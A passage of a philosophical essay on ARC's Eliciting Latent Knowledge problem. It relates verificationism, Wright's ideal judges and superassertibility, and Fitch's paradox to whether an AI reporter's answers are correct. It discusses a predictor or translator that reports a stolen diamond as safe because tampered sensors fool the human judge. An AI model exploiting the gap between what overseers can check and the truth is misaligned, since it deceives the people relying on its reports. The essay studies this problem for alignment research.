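3. "The diamond is in the room" is true if and only if the diamond is in the room.

Together, the two premises imply that the diamond is in the room if and only if the judge would conclude that it is. If both premises hold by definition, then so does this equivalence, and the result is a version of the view that truth is what ideal inquiry would accept.

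The third premise is hard to deny. It is an instance of Tarski's T-schema, which, as *ELK Thought Dump* points out, explains nothing about how words connect with the world. So anyone who wants to keep the definition and avoid verificationism has to give up the second premise. The definition then works like the rule in football that makes a referee's decision final. If he awards a goal, it counts even when film later shows that the ball never crossed the line. His decision settles the score without changing where the ball went. "Correct" can be a technical term for scoring reports in the same way. But then a correct report can be false, and the owner, who wanted to know where his diamond was, has to ask how often correct reports are false.

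### Whether the verdict tracks the fact or makes it so

Suppose the judge is so good that he concludes that the diamond is in the room exactly when it is. Two people can agree that such a judge's opinion always matches the facts but disagree about whether it tracks the facts or makes them so. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises this kind of question when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The philosopher Crispin Wright asks the same about ideal judges, most fully in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992).

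Wright suggests conditions the link would have to meet before we could say that the judge's opinion makes something so. We should be able to know the link by reflection alone. The description of good judging conditions must be substantial, not just "whatever it takes to get the answer right", and it mustn't depend on the facts in question. There must also be no better explanation of why opinion and fact agree. Wright thinks colors are a plausible case. Perhaps being red is partly a matter of looking red to people with normal sight in good light.

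He thinks shapes are different. To judge an object's shape well, a person has to look at it from several positions. The judgment is reliable only if the object keeps its shape while the person moves around it, so a description of good conditions has to mention facts about shape. Similarly, an inspector's visit to the vault settles where the diamond was only if nobody moves it while the inspector is on the way, and that is a fact about the diamond's location. The clause that protects the standard from the thief who steals only when nobody inspects therefore also shows that the verdict doesn't make it true that the diamond is in the room.

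The direction of explanation also counts against verificationism. A good inspector says that the pedestal is empty because light reaches his eyes from an empty pedestal. If we replaced him with a more gullible man, the verdict might change, but the diamond would stay where it was. A verificationist can fairly answer that only an ideal inspector's verdict counts, so the gullible man's is irrelevant. But the verificationist must still explain why the ideal inspector says what he says, and the obvious explanation begins with where the diamond is.

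On the other side, *ELK Thought Dump* argues that when Alice judges whether Bob's beliefs are true, she can compare them only with her own beliefs, never directly with reality. If she finds that they correspond, that means only that she and Bob agree. A commenter objected that their agreement doesn't make Bob's beliefs correspond to reality. Demski had already acknowledged that Alice could be mistaken, and had said that the concept of truth independent of any agent still needed explaining.

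His point about Alice is right, but it concerns how she checks a belief, not what makes the belief true. A person can measure a table only with a ruler, but the table has a length even if every ruler is wrong. Demski himself finds it unsatisfactory to define truth as the successful prediction of observations. He calls this solipsistic because it excludes truths about other people or external objects and gives agents with different sensors no common language. People can say "west" and "east" when "left" and "right" would depend on which way the speaker is facing, and they similarly need words for the diamond that don't depend on whose camera is filming it.

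### What ARC asks the human to understand

Christiano and colleagues take the tracking view. They say that the questions they care about "refer to objective properties of the outside world", and their account of the direct translator depends on this. Both the predictor's model and the human's make good predictions because each corresponds to reality in some way, so translation should go from the predictor's model to reality and then to the human's model. A standard based only on the judge's conclusions would not require the step through reality.

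The standard requires that the human understand the question. This doesn't make it a form of verificationism, because understanding a question is a much weaker requirement than being able to verify the answer. Most people understand the claim that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died, though nobody will ever check it.

Dummett would ask what this understanding consists in. The best answer is probably that people learn what "in the room" means from cases they can check, then apply the same idea to cases they can't. A child who has seen a toy put away in a cupboard doesn't need a new concept to understand that a toy is in a locked one. Dummett demanded an account of how anyone manifests their understanding of the cases they can't check, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was entitled to one. ARC doesn't have to settle this, since its counterexamples mostly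 involve thefts that someone in the right place could have seen.

Two features of ARC's method look more verificationist than they are. The first is that its signs of a model's knowledge include observable effects, and a theft that left no lasting trace on any sensor would have none. But Christiano and colleagues say that these signs aren't necessary for knowledge. Their absence would at most leave it unclear whether the model knew about the theft, and wouldn't change the fact that the diamond was stolen.

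The other is that they let human judgment settle what a model knew. Similarly, a jury may have the final say on whether a man knew that a painting was stolen, but its verdict doesn't make the painting stolen.

A training method can be verificationist in effect even if none of its designers are verificationists. An early proposal, in *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, translates between world models by matching each state in one with a state in the other that behaves in the same way. Christiano and colleagues describe what this would do with a tampered sensor. Suppose the diamond is gone and the camera has been rigged (X), but the human seems to see a situation in which the diamond is safe (Y). Matching X with Y reproduces everything that the human's model predicts, so it gets the best possible score. The intended match for X was "the diamond is gone and the sensors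 look as they would in Y", but the method would not favor this match because it compares only how things behave from the human's point of view.

### Fitch's argument

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that raises a general problem for the view that every truth can be known. It shows that if every truth can be known, every truth is known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers rediscovered the proof in 1976 and took it to refute verificationism.

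Let Kp mean that somebody knows p at some time. The proof needs two assumptions about knowledge. Nobody can know something false, and anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. The principle under attack is that if p is true, it is possible for somebody to know p:

p → ◊Kp

where ◊ means "it is possible that". The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that somebody knows this: "p is true, and nobody ever knows p."
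2. Then somebody knows p, because it is the first half of what he knows.
3. He also knows the second half, that nobody ever knows p. Since nobody can know something false, nobody ever knows p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 can't be true in any possible situation. Nobody could know "p is true, and nobody ever knows p."
5. Now suppose that there is some truth that nobody ever knows. Then "p is true, and nobody ever knows p" is itself true for some p.
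6. By the principle, it is possible for somebody to know it. Step 4 has just ruled this out.
7. So no truth is never known. Every truth is known by somebody at some time.

Hardly anyone can accept the last step. Nobody ever counted Caesar's hairs, yet presumably the number was either odd or even.

Suppose the diamond was gone from the vault at midnight and nobody ever establishes this. Then the statement "the diamond was gone at midnight, and nobody ever establishes it" is true, but nobody can establish it, because a detective who proved the first half would make the second half false. This holds even if the theft would be easy to discover, as long as no one happens to look.

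The same sentence causes a difficulty for an honest reporter. The predictor might contain the information that the diamond is gone and that no human will ever know it. If the reporter tells the owner this, and he comes to know that the diamond is gone, the report becomes false, and no training method could fix that. The owner can avoid the problem by asking only whether the diamond is gone, because the answer to that question remains true after he hears it.

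### Replies to Fitch

Defenders of knowable truth have three main replies, and each has a counterpart in the vault.

Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that the last step of Fitch's proof needs classical logic. Dummett preferred intuitionistic logic, in which showing that something can't be false isn't enough to prove it true. In that logic, the proof doesn't establish that every truth is known, but it still shows that if nobody ever knows that the diamond is gone, then it isn't gone. An intuitionist can soften this by saying that we could assert "nobody ever knows" only if we could rule out that anyone will ever find out. Even so, if a thief could guarantee that nobody would ever find out, it would apparently follow that there was no theft.

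A second reply restricts the principle. Neil Tennant applies it only to statements that somebody could know without contradiction, and in 2001 Dummett limited it to basic statements, from which we build more complicated ones. Either restriction would allow "the diamond is gone" but exclude "the diamond is gone, and nobody ever establishes it." Critics complain that the restrictions avoid the paradox without explaining why the remaining truths should all be knowable. This matters less for the ideal-judge standard, because ARC already limits itself to narrow questions for reasons unrelated to Fitch.

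Dorothy Edgington's 1985 reply is the most useful here. She proposed that if something is true in the actual situation, someone in another possible situation could know that it is. A hypothetical detective in a slightly different world could know that the diamond is gone in ours and that nobody here ever finds out. Since he isn't one of us, his knowing this doesn't make it false. If the idealized judge answers questions about the actual room, he is a hypothetical detective of this kind. Williamson objected that such a person would have trouble thinking about our world in particular, because he has no contact with it and can't single it out from countless others like it.

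Fitch's argument therefore refutes the claim that every truth is knowable, but it does little to undermine a standard for questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. A more serious problem for the standard concerns the judge.

### A judge who can be fooled or a definition that is empty

We can describe an idealized judge by his equipment or by his success. The equipment might be ten cameras, an X-ray machine, a century of additional physics or unlimited time to study the predictor. Some deception might still get past everything on the list, however long it is. The definition would then count "the diamond is safe" as correct even though it is false.

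To prevent this, we could stipulate that the judge knows every relevant fact, so that nothing can fool him. But one relevant fact is where the diamond is. The definition then amounts to this:

"The diamond is in the room" is correct if and only if someone who knows whether the diamond is in the room would say that it is.

Everyone can accept that, including people who think the diamond's location doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It isn't verificationism, because the judge's knowledge depends on the fact. But we can't use it to work out which reports are correct unless we already have some other account of where the diamond is. Wright required good conditions to be substantial in order to exclude definitions of this sort.

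Adding equipment step by step doesn't resolve the dilemma. Each addition exposes some fakes and misses others, and if we keep adding equipment until no fake could go undetected, we are choosing it by whether it gives the correct answer about the diamond.

The best reply I expect from a defender uses another of Wright's ideas, superassertibility. A statement is superassertible if somebody could have good grounds for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. This describes the judge by a process of improvement, without fixing his equipment or stipulating that he succeeds. The camera gives the owner grounds to say that the diamond is safe. If weighing the object on the pedestal would show that it is too light, those grounds don't survive, and "the diamond is safe" isn't superassertible even if nobody ever weighs it.

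Many things count as improvements in our information, including a better theory of transistors and a correct reading of the predictor's internal state. "The diamond is safe" could be superassertible and false only if no later evidence, inside the AI or outside it, would count decisively against the claim. In that case the predictor probably hasn't kept track of the diamond either, so an honest reporter would have no better answer to give.

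The difficulty is the word "improvement". If tiny machines in the room make every test give the result the inspector expects, he has more evidence after each test but is no better informed. To exclude forged results, we have to say that they don't count as improvements because they are misleading, which means that they point away from the truth. The dilemma then returns in a smaller form, because we have described part of the process by its success at finding the truth.

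A more promising middle position is to give the judge a complete and accurate description of the room at some lower level, such as the position of every atom, and ask him only whether a room like that has a diamond in it. He applies the human concept of a diamond to facts he has been given. The definition isn't empty, because the description never mentions diamonds. No fake can fool him, because the description doesn't come from any sensor. This isn't verificationism either, since it takes the truth about the atoms as given.

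*ELK Thought Dump* explains the problem with relying on such a description. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "radical interpreter", who knows all the physical facts and has to work out what a language means. Demski objects that even someone who sees reality directly must see it in some form, so any precise version of the story assumes what reality consists of. If atoms turn out to be the wrong level of description, the judge's record may leave out something that matters, or he may be unable to read the record he needs. The owner of the vault also has no such record to give him.

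Dividing the work this way shows where a judge's verdict might make an answer right. In ARC's borderline case, a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one. A complete record shows where every atom went but leaves open whether the stone on the pedestal is still the same diamond. Perhaps that depends only on what thoughtful people would say with the record in front of them. But ARC's questions are ones like whether somebody stole the diamond last night, and a judge can only discover the answers to those.
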